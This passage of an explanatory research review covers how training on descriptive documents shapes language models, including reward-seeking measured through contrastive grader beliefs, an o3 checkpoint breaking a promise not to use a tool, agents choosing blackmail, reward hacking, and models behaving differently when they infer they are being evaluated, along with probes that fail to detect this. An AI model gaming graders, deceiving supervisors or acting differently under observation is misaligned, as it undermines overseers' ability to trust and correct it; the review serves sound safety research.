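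The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. Yet the charter model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as before.

The loss may explain why so few examples were enough. When both motives give the same answer, a model with either one already predicts that answer well, so training does little to change the motive. When an example's answer is the profitable crew and the model gives that crew a probability of only 10%, the loss is higher, at $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$. The 164 examples can therefore have most of the influence on which motive the model learns, whatever the other 8,028 contain.

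The charter has seven rules that can decide a choice, and Baines and colleagues left two of them out of the examples. When all the examples favored the charter, the documents raised compliance with the two missing rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. Some of the documents included worked cases involving these rules. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions of the same length in tokens, so part of the apparent effect of description again came from demonstration.

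Training on examples that omit a rule can also make a model follow it less often. In a second setting, the documents describe an invented version of Python. Before training on coding examples, the largest model used four of the language's rules in 75% of the tests designed for them. After training on 1,024 examples that showed only other rules, it used those four in 50%. The model may have learned from what the examples left out, as in the Llama replication of the reward-model experiment.

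The method of post-training also mattered. In a model with 26 billion weights, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in the documents, and then chose the profitable crew. The model could still draw on the documents, but training had rewarded answers that could come from either following the charter or seeking profit.

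The effect of model spec midtraining held up somewhat better when later training examples contradicted the documents. Li and colleagues tested whether models working as agents would take harmful actions such as blackmail. Alignment examples alone reduced the rate in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 48%, and adding documents before the examples reduced it to 5%. Baines and colleagues found nearly the same figures on the released models, then trained their own versions with some examples reversed. With 2% reversed, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With 20% reversed, it was 67% even with the documents, about the same as for the original model.

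These results complicate the claim that documents cannot override what a model has already learned. Qwen2.5 had a strong tendency toward harmful actions, and the documents helped remove most of it when the examples encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Documents seem to be most effective when they help a model interpret later examples in a way those examples already support. The hacking documents lacked this support, because rewarding a model for hacking gives it no evidence that it should behave well elsewhere.

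### Evidence from activations

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Jose and Stastny looked at activations, so the supposed links between hacking and misconduct are inferences from behavior. Hahm and colleagues intervened on activations in the models trained on invented characters. They took the average difference in activations between replies with and without one of the character's traits. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained only on the documents produced that trait, and at some layers and strengths it also produced the character's other trait. The other trait reached 60%, 90% and 70% for the three characters, and did not appear in a model without the documents.

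The two traits might simply have had overlapping directions. If $v_1$ is the direction for the first trait and $v_2$ the direction for the second, the researchers removed the overlap by using

$$v_1' = v_1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{v_2 \cdot v_2}\, v_2,$$

which has no component along $v_2$. The second trait still reached 70%, 80% and 60%. These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, so they overstate the typical effect, and removing a single direction may leave other traces of the second trait. Still, they suggest that the documents created a connection in the weights that later layers use once the first trait is active. Such a connection would explain why the models showed neither trait after the documents alone, and why simply prompting for the first trait also brought out the second in roughly half of replies.

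The same approach could test Jose and Stastny's explanation. Researchers could find a direction for misconduct in Llama's activations and measure how far the activations lie along it while the model writes a hack, before any reinforcement learning. If the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct, activations should lie further along that direction in the document-trained model than in the original, even though the document-trained model calls hacking acceptable. Suppressing the direction during reinforcement learning should then remove much of the additional misalignment. If it did not, the extra misconduct would have to come from some other change the documents made.

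## Opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards

A description of someone else's preferences should change a model's behavior only if the model tends to act on those preferences, as the documents about reward-model biases illustrate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses documents containing such descriptions to measure this tendency. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

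Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. It differs from reward hacking, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. In one clear case of reward-seeking, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata indicating that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

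### Why one set of documents is not enough

Suppose a model trains on documents stating that the grader prefers list comprehensions, which build a list in a single Python expression, to for-loops, which build it step by step. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to help them. Or the documents' mentions of comprehensions may just have made the model more likely to write them, regardless of who likes them.

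The second explanation complicated an early trial. The team trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which a fictional EU regulation requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Test models with different loyalties all changed their behavior by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the team could not use the trial to tell them apart.

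Højmark and colleagues therefore use two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy of a model trains on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The first copy has little basis to infer that users want comprehensions, because half of its documents say that users prefer for-loops. The effect of salience should mostly cancel out when the copies are compared, since both train on documents about the same authorities and the same ways of building a list.

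The documents covered four authorities: an OpenAI code grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which the team expected to matter little in coding. Besides comprehensions and loops, they covered the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when one occurs. Each authority had 4,600 documents for each preference, or about 10 million tokens, and the team matched the token counts to within about 500. In one document, a speaker at a staff meeting says that OpenAI's chief executive regards double quotes as a commitment.

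None of the documents was supposed to show AI models adopting a convention, because a model could imitate that. The team also left out the ordinary web pages and the tag that Slocum and colleagues had used to prevent stray mentions of implanted claims, because it wanted the claims to come up more readily. In early experiments, models had answered direct questions about the claims correctly but often failed to use them in coding tasks.

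### The grader gap

In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team defines the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of answers with a feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the documents describe the grader as preferring $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that they describe the other authority as preferring the alternative.

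Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points toward the grader's preference. If the documents also made comprehensions more salient and raised both rates by ten points, the gap would still be 30. If the original rates were reversed, the gap would be −30, and the model would be following the users.

Rates near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher, respectively, so the team reports most results as differences in log-odds. The invented rates of 70% and 40% differ by 1.25 in log-odds. Rates of 98% and 90%, also invented, differ by 1.69, though they are only eight percentage points apart.

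### Four checkpoints of one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding choices and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task, from short Python exercises to scenarios in which the model could disable a monitoring system. For this comparison, they looked only at the style of the code.

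On average, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, leadership and EU law during training. The gaps among the other three stayed small. The grader's advantage grew clearly on the short Python exercises, but not on every task. On one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the team estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

For the average of all 14 tasks, the same probability rounds to 1.000 in each comparison with the grader. That figure accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not in the finetuning. For each pair of authorities, the team used the same six finetuned copies per checkpoint in all 14 tasks, so the tasks are not independent confirmations. When the team repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by four to six points. The noise from finetuning is therefore probably small, though the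 five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. All of this evidence comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They tested the model on a coding task that requires a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needs, the model must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

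| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little in how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, while learning that it rewards honesty nearly eliminated the behavior. Perhaps reinforcement learning on code had already taught the model that graders reward finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The team suspects this is because all the documents mention honesty and promises. OpenAI suggested a similar effect of subject matter in its study of alignment midtraining.

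In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Its honesty again depended on the grader's supposed preference much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

In a transcript the team chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It called this a "doc snippet" from the scenario, although the prompt contained no such text. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway. The model evidently retrieved the description while answering, acknowledged the conflict, and acted on what it expected the grader to reward.

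The honesty documents are less purely descriptive than the ones about coding style. They describe situations in which a rule blocks a task, and state whether an agent earns reward by secretly breaking the rule or by admitting failure. These stories can come close to demonstrations, and they resemble the test. But both checkpoints were trained on the same stories, so the stories alone cannot explain why the gap was so much larger at the late checkpoint.

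### Models with a known preference

A faulty method might show a preference for the grader in any model. To check this, the team trained three test models from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, each test model favored the authority it was trained to please. The grader model favored the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On three other coding tasks, the grader and leadership models again gave the expected results, but the user model slightly favored the grader.

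Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the user model rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training had changed the user model's stated priority less thoroughly than the others'. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 94% and 99% of the time. Training had still moved it toward users on all four tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method can misidentify which of two authorities a model favors. The method is more dependable for measuring changes between versions of the same model, as in the main o3 result.

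The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both had learned to pass by altering the test files. The table gives the average grader gap on comprehensions, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mention the tricks these models had learned, so the increase suggests that learning to hack made them more responsive to graders in general. The weaker result for Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. But Kimi comes from another company, so documents about OpenAI may affect it less. It also seldom mentioned some of the claims. In the promise-breaking task, it mentioned who prefers which kind of error handling in about 1% of its reasoning, and it almost never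 wrote code that handles errors.

### Did later checkpoints absorb the documents better?

The late o3 checkpoint might have had no stronger preference for pleasing graders than the early one, and might simply have been better at learning from documents. The small gaps between the other authorities do not rule this out, because a model that favors neither users nor leadership would show almost no gap between them however well it learned their preferences. But a mild preference for the grader, present from the start, would become more visible as the model learned the documents better.

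All four checkpoints answered almost perfectly when asked directly what the grader prefers. They also recalled the other authority's preference at high rates that did not change systematically with training. Judging by these answers, the later checkpoints had not stored more of the documents than the earlier ones.

Later checkpoints brought up the documents more often while working. On ten of the tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned an authority's preference rose from roughly 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Later checkpoints also tended to attribute the preferences more accurately. On one task, the share of mentions that matched the documents rose from 75% to 95%.

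To see whether this explained the result, the team kept only answers in which the model correctly recalled at least one preference and misattributed none. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each of the three comparisons. However, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, and none on several, so the averages cover only seven or eight of the 14 tasks. The remaining early answers may also be unrepresentative, since a model that spontaneously thinks about a grader may be in an unusual state.

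The evidence gave less support to other explanations. The gap grew even among answers with similar lengths of reasoning. The late checkpoint rated the documents less realistic than the early one did, by at most about 0.9 points on a 20-point scale, and the drop was similar for all four authorities. There was therefore no sign that the late checkpoint found the documents about graders more believable than the rest.

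A better argument against general absorption comes from the four tasks where the team counted mentions of each authority. Almost all the mentions were of the grader, while those of users, leadership and EU law stayed near zero at every checkpoint. If the late checkpoint had become better at applying documents of any kind, it should have mentioned users' preferences more often too. A more direct test would be to train the same checkpoints on an unrelated claim, such as the false baking temperature, and ask them for oven code.

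The same finding complicates the claim that the model sides with the grader *against* users. A model that considers only the grader has not chosen the grader over users. Written reasoning may omit some of what influences an answer, but in many of these cases the model may have come to focus on graders without rejecting anyone else's wishes.

### The same preferences in a prompt

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less work than training each copy on 9,200 documents. When the team tried this, both o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but its advantage over users and leadership did not grow consistently with training. With the preferences in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 to 69 points, while its advantage over leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system prompt, both advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

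Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint more often treats such a prompt as a test. In one case, it considered that it might be being tested on whether it would obey OpenAI's leadership even if that lowered its grade, and it wrote code in the style the leadership preferred. But such clear cases were rare, and the late checkpoint was worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink the gap even if it didn't suspect a test. The team trusts the documents partly because they gave the expected result, that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. Prompts and documents gave conflicting results, so the case that reward-seeking grew depends on whether the documents avoided the suspicion that prompts can arouse.

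The team looked for such suspicion by having other models scan about 80,000 answers from models trained on the documents, then reviewing by hand the answers flagged as most suspicious. They found one in which a model said an implanted claim might be a red herring. This is some evidence that the models believed the claims, but the search could only find doubts that a model wrote down.

### A description needs a disposition

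The early and late checkpoints trained on the same documents and could recall the grader's preferences about equally well, but they differed greatly in how much they acted on them. The documents determined which behavior the model would associate with reward, but how much this affected its actions depended on its earlier training. A description of what a grader rewards therefore changes a model's behavior only if the model is disposed to act on it. Researchers deliberately trained this disposition into Haiku, whereas in o3 it seems to have developed during training meant to improve the model's abilities.

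A disposition can also interfere with recall. The team took the test model that was loyal to OpenAI's leadership and trained it on documents in which EU law favors comprehensions and the leadership favors for-loops. The model could almost always state what the leadership preferred, but it correctly stated which style EU law favors only 27% of the time. When the team trained it only on the documents about EU law, its recall of the style EU law favors rose to 100%.

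In a repeat of the 27% test, the model's reasoning described both preferences correctly in 18% of its answers about EU law, but the model then gave the leadership's preference because it thought the leadership would want that. In another 33%, it swapped the two preferences. That could be ordinary confusion between similar documents, although the model answered 99% of questions about the leadership correctly. A poor score on a recall test can therefore reflect what the model is inclined to say as well as what it failed to learn.

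The experiments provide causal evidence because the two copies of each checkpoint differed only in which authority the documents paired with which preference. The team did not examine activations, so the experiments do not show where the link is inside the model. The results do count against an explanation based on a constant vector that carries only the documents' subject, because such a vector would affect both copies in nearly the same way.

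A learned association might still explain the behavior. If reinforcement learning had led o3 to represent a grader whenever it writes code, and the documents had linked "grader" to "comprehensions", o3 would write more comprehensions without aiming at reward. Haiku's RM-bias features, which were active in every chat, might contribute to its behavior similarly. As with Pangolin, negative statements would help distinguish the two possibilities. If the training documents said only that the grader penalizes comprehensions, a model seeking reward would avoid them.

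Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 provides causal evidence from a different model's activations. Steering against that model's representation of graders lowered its reward in training environments, though the steering mainly changed its habits of style and presentation.

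## A described rule that depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested

The preferences in the grader documents applied to every coding task, but many rules apply only under some condition. To follow a conditional rule from a description, a model must apply the rule to itself and determine whether the condition holds. Donnelly and colleagues tested this with their corpus about an invented company, Guild AI. In the corpus, Guild AI's X100 models put one section sign (§) in an answer whenever they classify the conversation as an evaluation.

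The documents define the condition fairly loosely. They state that a word like "test" is not enough by itself and that the condition depends on a broader pattern of cues, such as grading language, standardized formats or prompts that probe for harmful behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a chat model with 27 billion weights, on these documents and then on example replies. Before training, the model wrote § in less than 1% of its replies on every test set, so nearly every § in the results comes from the training.

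### The same questions under different prompts

The researchers gave the finished model questions from existing tests, as well as messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The table gives the share of replies that contained §.

| Prompts | No system prompt | "You are an X100" | X100, under evaluation | X100, not under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
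| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0% |
| WildChat (users' messages) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Agentic Misalignment (office scenarios) | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Identifying the model as an X100 raised the rates only modestly, because it already followed the rule on most exam questions without a system prompt. The early chatbot tests, by contrast, always named the chatbot or its maker. Qwen had apparently taken on the X100 identity during training. When the researchers asked it without a system prompt whether it was an X100 model, it said yes. It could also explain when an X100 would write §, but when asked a general question about special tokens, it reasoned about Guild AI's confidentiality and gave an evasive answer.

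None of the prompts gave the model a different identity, so the results don't show whether its use of § depends on being called an X100. A prompt that introduced it as another company's model would test this. If the model stopped writing §, it would be following a rule about X100s, but if it continued, the training would have produced a habit that doesn't depend on the name.

The evidence about the condition is clearer. Telling the model that it was undergoing a capability evaluation raised the rate of § from 5% to 94% on HarmBench, and telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate from 99.7% to 0.1% on MMLU. The model was therefore responding to the meaning of these statements, because both should have raised the rate if training had only associated § with words about evaluation. Telling the model that it was deployed for a business customer had little effect on MMLU, where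 the rate was still 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still undergo an evaluation.

When a prompt did not make clear whether it was a test, the model applied a narrower condition than the documents described. The researchers compared its replies with the original Qwen's reasoning about the same prompts. The trained model wrote § 72% of the time when the original had remarked that a prompt resembled a test question, and 17% of the time for other prompts. It wrote § only 11% of the time when the original had suspected that the user was testing it, compared with 24% for other prompts. The documents count prompts that probe for harmful behavior as evaluations, yet the model rarely wrote § in reply to HarmBench's harmful requests unless a prompt announced an evaluation.

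In the office scenarios, the model almost never wrote §, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. In those cases it didn't have to infer that it was being tested, so it evidently failed to apply the rule. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the format of the scenarios, which differs greatly from that of the example replies. If they are right, the examples helped determine where the model applies the rule.

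### What the documents contributed

The later training used 5,000 example replies and then about 31,600 pairs of better and worse replies. The good replies contained § when the prompt was a test question but not when it was a WildChat message. In half of the pairs, the worse reply broke this rule. The later training therefore taught the rule by example, as well as removing the model's spoken reasoning about tests. Some of the examples had no system prompt, so the 90.8% on MMLU does not show that the documents alone made the model apply the rule to itself.

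However, the example replies came from the model trained only on the documents. In more than 14,000 of them, the model had written § in reply to a test question, so the documents alone had led it to do so many times. The examples don't show how often it did so, because the researchers discarded the replies that broke the rule. When a prompt identified the documents-only model as an X100, it mentioned § in its reasoning for 56% of replies across eight test sets. That figure measures how often the model considered the sign, which is closer to recalling the rule than to following it. Training the original Qwen on the same examples without the documents would show how much of the final behavior the examples alone can produce.

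The selection of examples may also explain why the model applies such a narrow condition. If the documents-only model seldom wrote § in reply to harmful requests from safety tests, few replies with § to such requests would have remained in the training data. WildChat, which contains a lot of toxic content, would have supplied similar requests with replies that lacked §. The later training could then have taught the model that harmful requests are not evaluations.

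An earlier test model provides better evidence about the effect of documents alone. Tim Hua and colleagues trained models to add type hints to Python code when they are being evaluated. Type hints are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The simplest version, a Nemotron model with 49 billion weights, was trained only on documents, which stated that evaluators prefer professional formatting, including type hints, while users prefer simple code. A researcher at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that this model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and in 12% when told that it was deployed. The original Nemotron used them 11–12% of the time in both cases.

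Documents can therefore produce a large conditional effect without demonstrations. But the researcher chose the two prompts because they gave the largest difference, and most other wordings had a much smaller effect. Like the documents about graders, these documents work only if the model is inclined to please evaluators. The § documents, in contrast, directly state what an X100 does.

Much of the type-hint effect depended on written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, all of the additional type hints appeared in answers whose reasoning mentioned the evaluation. When the prompt told it to answer immediately, it used type hints 25% of the time under evaluation and 11% in deployment.

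When a reply mentioned the evaluation, the researcher also had the model regenerate it until the mention disappeared. About half of the new replies still contained type hints, compared with a normal rate of about 10%. The remaining reasoning may have produced the effect through different wording, such as a remark about professional coding standards. Removing explicit mentions of a rule or its condition therefore doesn't remove every effect of written reasoning on the answer.

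### A rule attached to an existing internal state

Donnelly and colleagues used 16 pairs of short prompts written by Hua's team to investigate what happens inside the § model. One prompt in each pair suggests an evaluation ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:") and the other suggests ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:"). They ran these prompts through the original Qwen and subtracted its average activations for the ordinary-use prompts from those for the evaluation prompts to get a direction $v$. They then rescaled $v$ and added it to the trained model's activations at six layers. At each layer, the addition was about 10% as large as a typical activation.

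This steering raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% when the prompt identified the model as an X100. Steering in the opposite direction, at somewhat later layers, lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Accuracy on a separate set of questions fell by at most 3.6 points, so the steering had not simply damaged the model. Steering in random directions would still be a useful control.

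The original Qwen had never read the documents about Guild AI, so $v$ can only represent something about evaluations that the model had already learned, not the rule itself. Training probably connected this existing representation to §, so the model did not have to learn from scratch how to recognize a test.

Other models also have such a state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same 16 pairs with six models and measured how well the resulting direction separated test prompts from WildChat messages. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. In two Olmo models, the separation was present before post-training and became clearer afterwards. Test prompts and user messages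 also differ in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation.

Kroiz, Kocher and Hua found a similar result with the type-hint model in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* They extracted a direction from Nemotron before it was trained on the documents, then steered the trained model along that direction. This made type hints more or less common, depending on the sign of the steering, even when the prompt told the model not to reason first.

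The documents for that version of the model also included an invented condition, that any conversation involving a company called Wood Labs is an evaluation. The document-trained model often failed to apply this condition when the user's message suggested deployment, and Hua's team reduced these failures with further training on examples. Nemotron presumably already had a representation of evaluations, but it had to learn that Wood Labs indicates an evaluation. Documents may work best when a rule's condition matches something the model already represents. But the conflicting evidence in the user's message may have been enough to cause the failures here.

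The idea of evaluation alone is unlikely to be enough to produce §, because the prompt stating that the model is *not* being evaluated also brings up that idea, and it nearly eliminated §. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction $v$ represents only the idea of evaluation, rather than the conclusion that the model is being evaluated.

The existing state may also involve more than one direction. Steering away from evaluation lowered the rate on MMLU only to 90.6%, while the prompt denying an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. The exam format may lead to § through a mechanism that $v$ hardly affects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* divides the evaluation direction into one part for recognizing the situation and another for choosing an action. In a model finetuned to behave differently during evaluations, steering with the recognition part increased the evaluation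 behavior without a proportional increase in mentions of being tested. The original Qwen had no rule about §, so any connection from recognition to § must have come from training.

### A direction that steers but does not read

If the rule depends on an existing state, measuring that state should help predict which replies will contain §. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict this from activations before § appeared. They used ten linear probes, including $v$, and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. They also used activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into them. They built all three tools from the original Qwen, so none contained information about the new meaning of §.

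Reading $v$ worked best at the last token before the model's reasoning. The table compares the AUC of $v$ there with the effect of steering along it.

| Test set | § rate without steering | Toward evaluation | Toward deployment | AUC for predicting § |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0% | 0.44 |
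| BBH | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.93 |

On three of the four test sets, $v$ steered the behavior strongly but predicted it no better than guessing. The high score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, is misleading because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts § with an AUC of 0.97.

The other methods did somewhat better. The median AUC across the four sets was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best reading from the lens and 0.63 for the best oracle. Each was the best of many attempts on the same data. Neutral directions chosen in the same way as the probes had a 95th percentile of 0.69, so the best probe was not clearly better than an unrelated direction.

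There is a statistical reason why a direction can steer well and read poorly. The direction $v$ is a difference between two averages, which ignores how much the activations vary within each group. If $\Delta\mu$ is that difference and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within the groups, the best direction for separating them is, under simple assumptions,

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

For example, suppose an activation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. Ordinary prompts average $(0, 0)$ and test prompts average $(1, 1)$. Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Projecting activations onto $(1, 1)$ gives an AUC of only 0.56, because the variation in the first number hides the difference between the groups. The best probe, $(0.01, 1)$, gives the first number much less weight and reaches 0.76. But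 adding $(1, 1)$ to the ordinary average moves it to the test average, whereas adding $(0.01, 1)$ leaves the first number almost unchanged. If later layers rely on the first number, adding the better probe's direction will barely change the behavior.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this pattern in three chat models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference between averages. At steering strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe changed their preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, although some directions between them worked better than either.

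Conversely, a model can represent a concept in a way that steering doesn't affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering could strongly change a model's answers about which continent a place is on but had almost no effect on its answers about whether a number is odd or even. In such cases, the activations contain the concept, but the direction between the average activations doesn't line up with the words that express it.

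The statistics cannot fully explain the failures with §, because some of the probes used by Donnelly and colleagues were fitted specifically to separate the groups, and they did no better than the averages. Another possible reason is that steering moves activations further than they naturally vary between prompts. If activations vary little along a direction, a large push along it could change the behavior even though the natural differences predict almost nothing about that behavior. Results from Heidari and colleagues fit this explanation. In their six models, which had no implanted rule, the evaluation direction was at most weakly related to whether a reply mentioned a test, yet steering along it increased such mentions in several of the four models they steered. However, at least 93.9% of the unsteered replies contained no such mention, which left little for the direction to predict.

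The § sign may also be a poor label for what the model has recognized. On Triggers, a set of harmful tasks with hints of an artificial setting, the original Qwen suspected the user of testing it in 27% of its reasoning. The trained model wrote § in only 4.8% of its replies. If it still suspected tests as often as the original did, a probe that correctly detected those suspicions would score poorly at predicting §.

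Chance may further limit how well any method can predict the sign. Donnelly and colleagues used one reply per prompt because the overall rates stayed stable when they repeated the tests eight times. But a rate can stay stable even if different prompts produce § each time. On EvalAwareBench, the rate averaged 11.9% over 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between repeats. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of producing §, the expected standard deviation would be

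$$\sqrt{\frac{0.119 \times 0.881}{200}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. The stable rate is therefore compatible with chance deciding which EvalAwareBench replies contain §, in which case no earlier reading could predict them well. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, well below the 3.4 expected from chance alone, so the prompts themselves must matter much more. Predicting how often each prompt produces § over many repeats would be a fairer test of the probes.

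Probes have worked better on type-hint models. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained probes on non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment, then applied them to coding tasks. Even after the researchers removed all detected mentions of evaluation from the reasoning, the probes reached an AUC of 0.81 in a Nemotron model and 0.71 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Those tasks had contexts that resembled either evaluation or deployment, whereas the § probes had to distinguish replies to prompts from the same test set, under the same system prompt. Probes may therefore be more reliable at detecting whether a context resembles an evaluation than at predicting whether the model will apply a rule to a particular prompt.

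## Documents about the people who use AI

The documents about Guild AI described how an X100 behaves, so a model that treated itself as an X100 only had to match that description. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) instead trained models on documents about the people who use AI chatbots. If these documents change a model's behavior, the model can't simply be copying a description of an assistant.

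### Four accounts of the same users

The researchers started from 1,625 scenarios based on public usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each scenario gives a field of work or life, a person's role and a task the person does with an AI assistant. For each document, a language model first wrote an outline that left the person's motive blank. It then wrote four versions with the same invented names, genre and events, but a different motive in each.

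In one set of newspaper articles, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. In the prosocial version, the manager wants the product to work for people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancing version, the manager wants a better career by legitimate means, and in the task-focused version, the manager just wants to finish the paperwork. In the antisocial version, the manager is deceiving executives to get a bigger budget. Each article also reports that the manager's kind of motive is the main one among AI users in general.

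Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on the four corpora, with three runs per corpus. Each corpus had 12,358 documents, and each run covered about 43 million tokens, or roughly three passes through the corpus. As in the grader experiments, comparing models trained on opposite claims largely cancels the effect of the shared subject matter.

After training, the models' answers agreed with the documents. Only 6.7% of the original Qwen's answers endorsed the antisocial account, compared with 97.8% for the model trained on that account. Training also lowered the model's score for trust in people in general from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, although the documents covered only people who use AI.

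### A truth direction from before the training

To check whether the models also represented these claims as true, the researchers used a method that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler published in 2024. It models the activation for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements on that subject, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ represents truth in general. The direction $t_P$ also separates true from false, but it reverses when the statement contains a negation.

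*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a direction fitted only on affirmative statements mixes $t_G$ and $t_P$. Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, and the mixed direction is $t_G + t_P$. A true affirmative statement then scores $1 + 4 = 5$ along it, but a true negated statement scores $1 - 4 = -3$ and looks false. Fitting on both affirmative and negated statements separates $t_G$ from $t_P$.

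Kumar and colleagues fitted $t_G$ on the original Qwen, using 354 statements about cities, 354 about Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both sets. They took activations at the last token of each statement, in layer 49 of 64. They applied this direction to every trained model without refitting it.

The direction is fitted on the original model because one fitted after training could pick up something the documents had changed, such as a response to their style. If each model had its own direction, a difference between two models might also come from the directions rather than from how the models represent the claims. Training can shift how a model represents truth, which could leave the original direction out of date, but in the trained Qwen models the original direction still separated new true statements from false ones, with a median AUC of 0.96.

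Each trained model placed the claims from its own documents further toward "true" than the competing claims. The original model had placed the antisocial claims lowest, so training on the antisocial documents moved them from lowest to highest. When the researchers negated the claims, all 12 models placed their own claims closer to "false" and the competing claims closer to "true".

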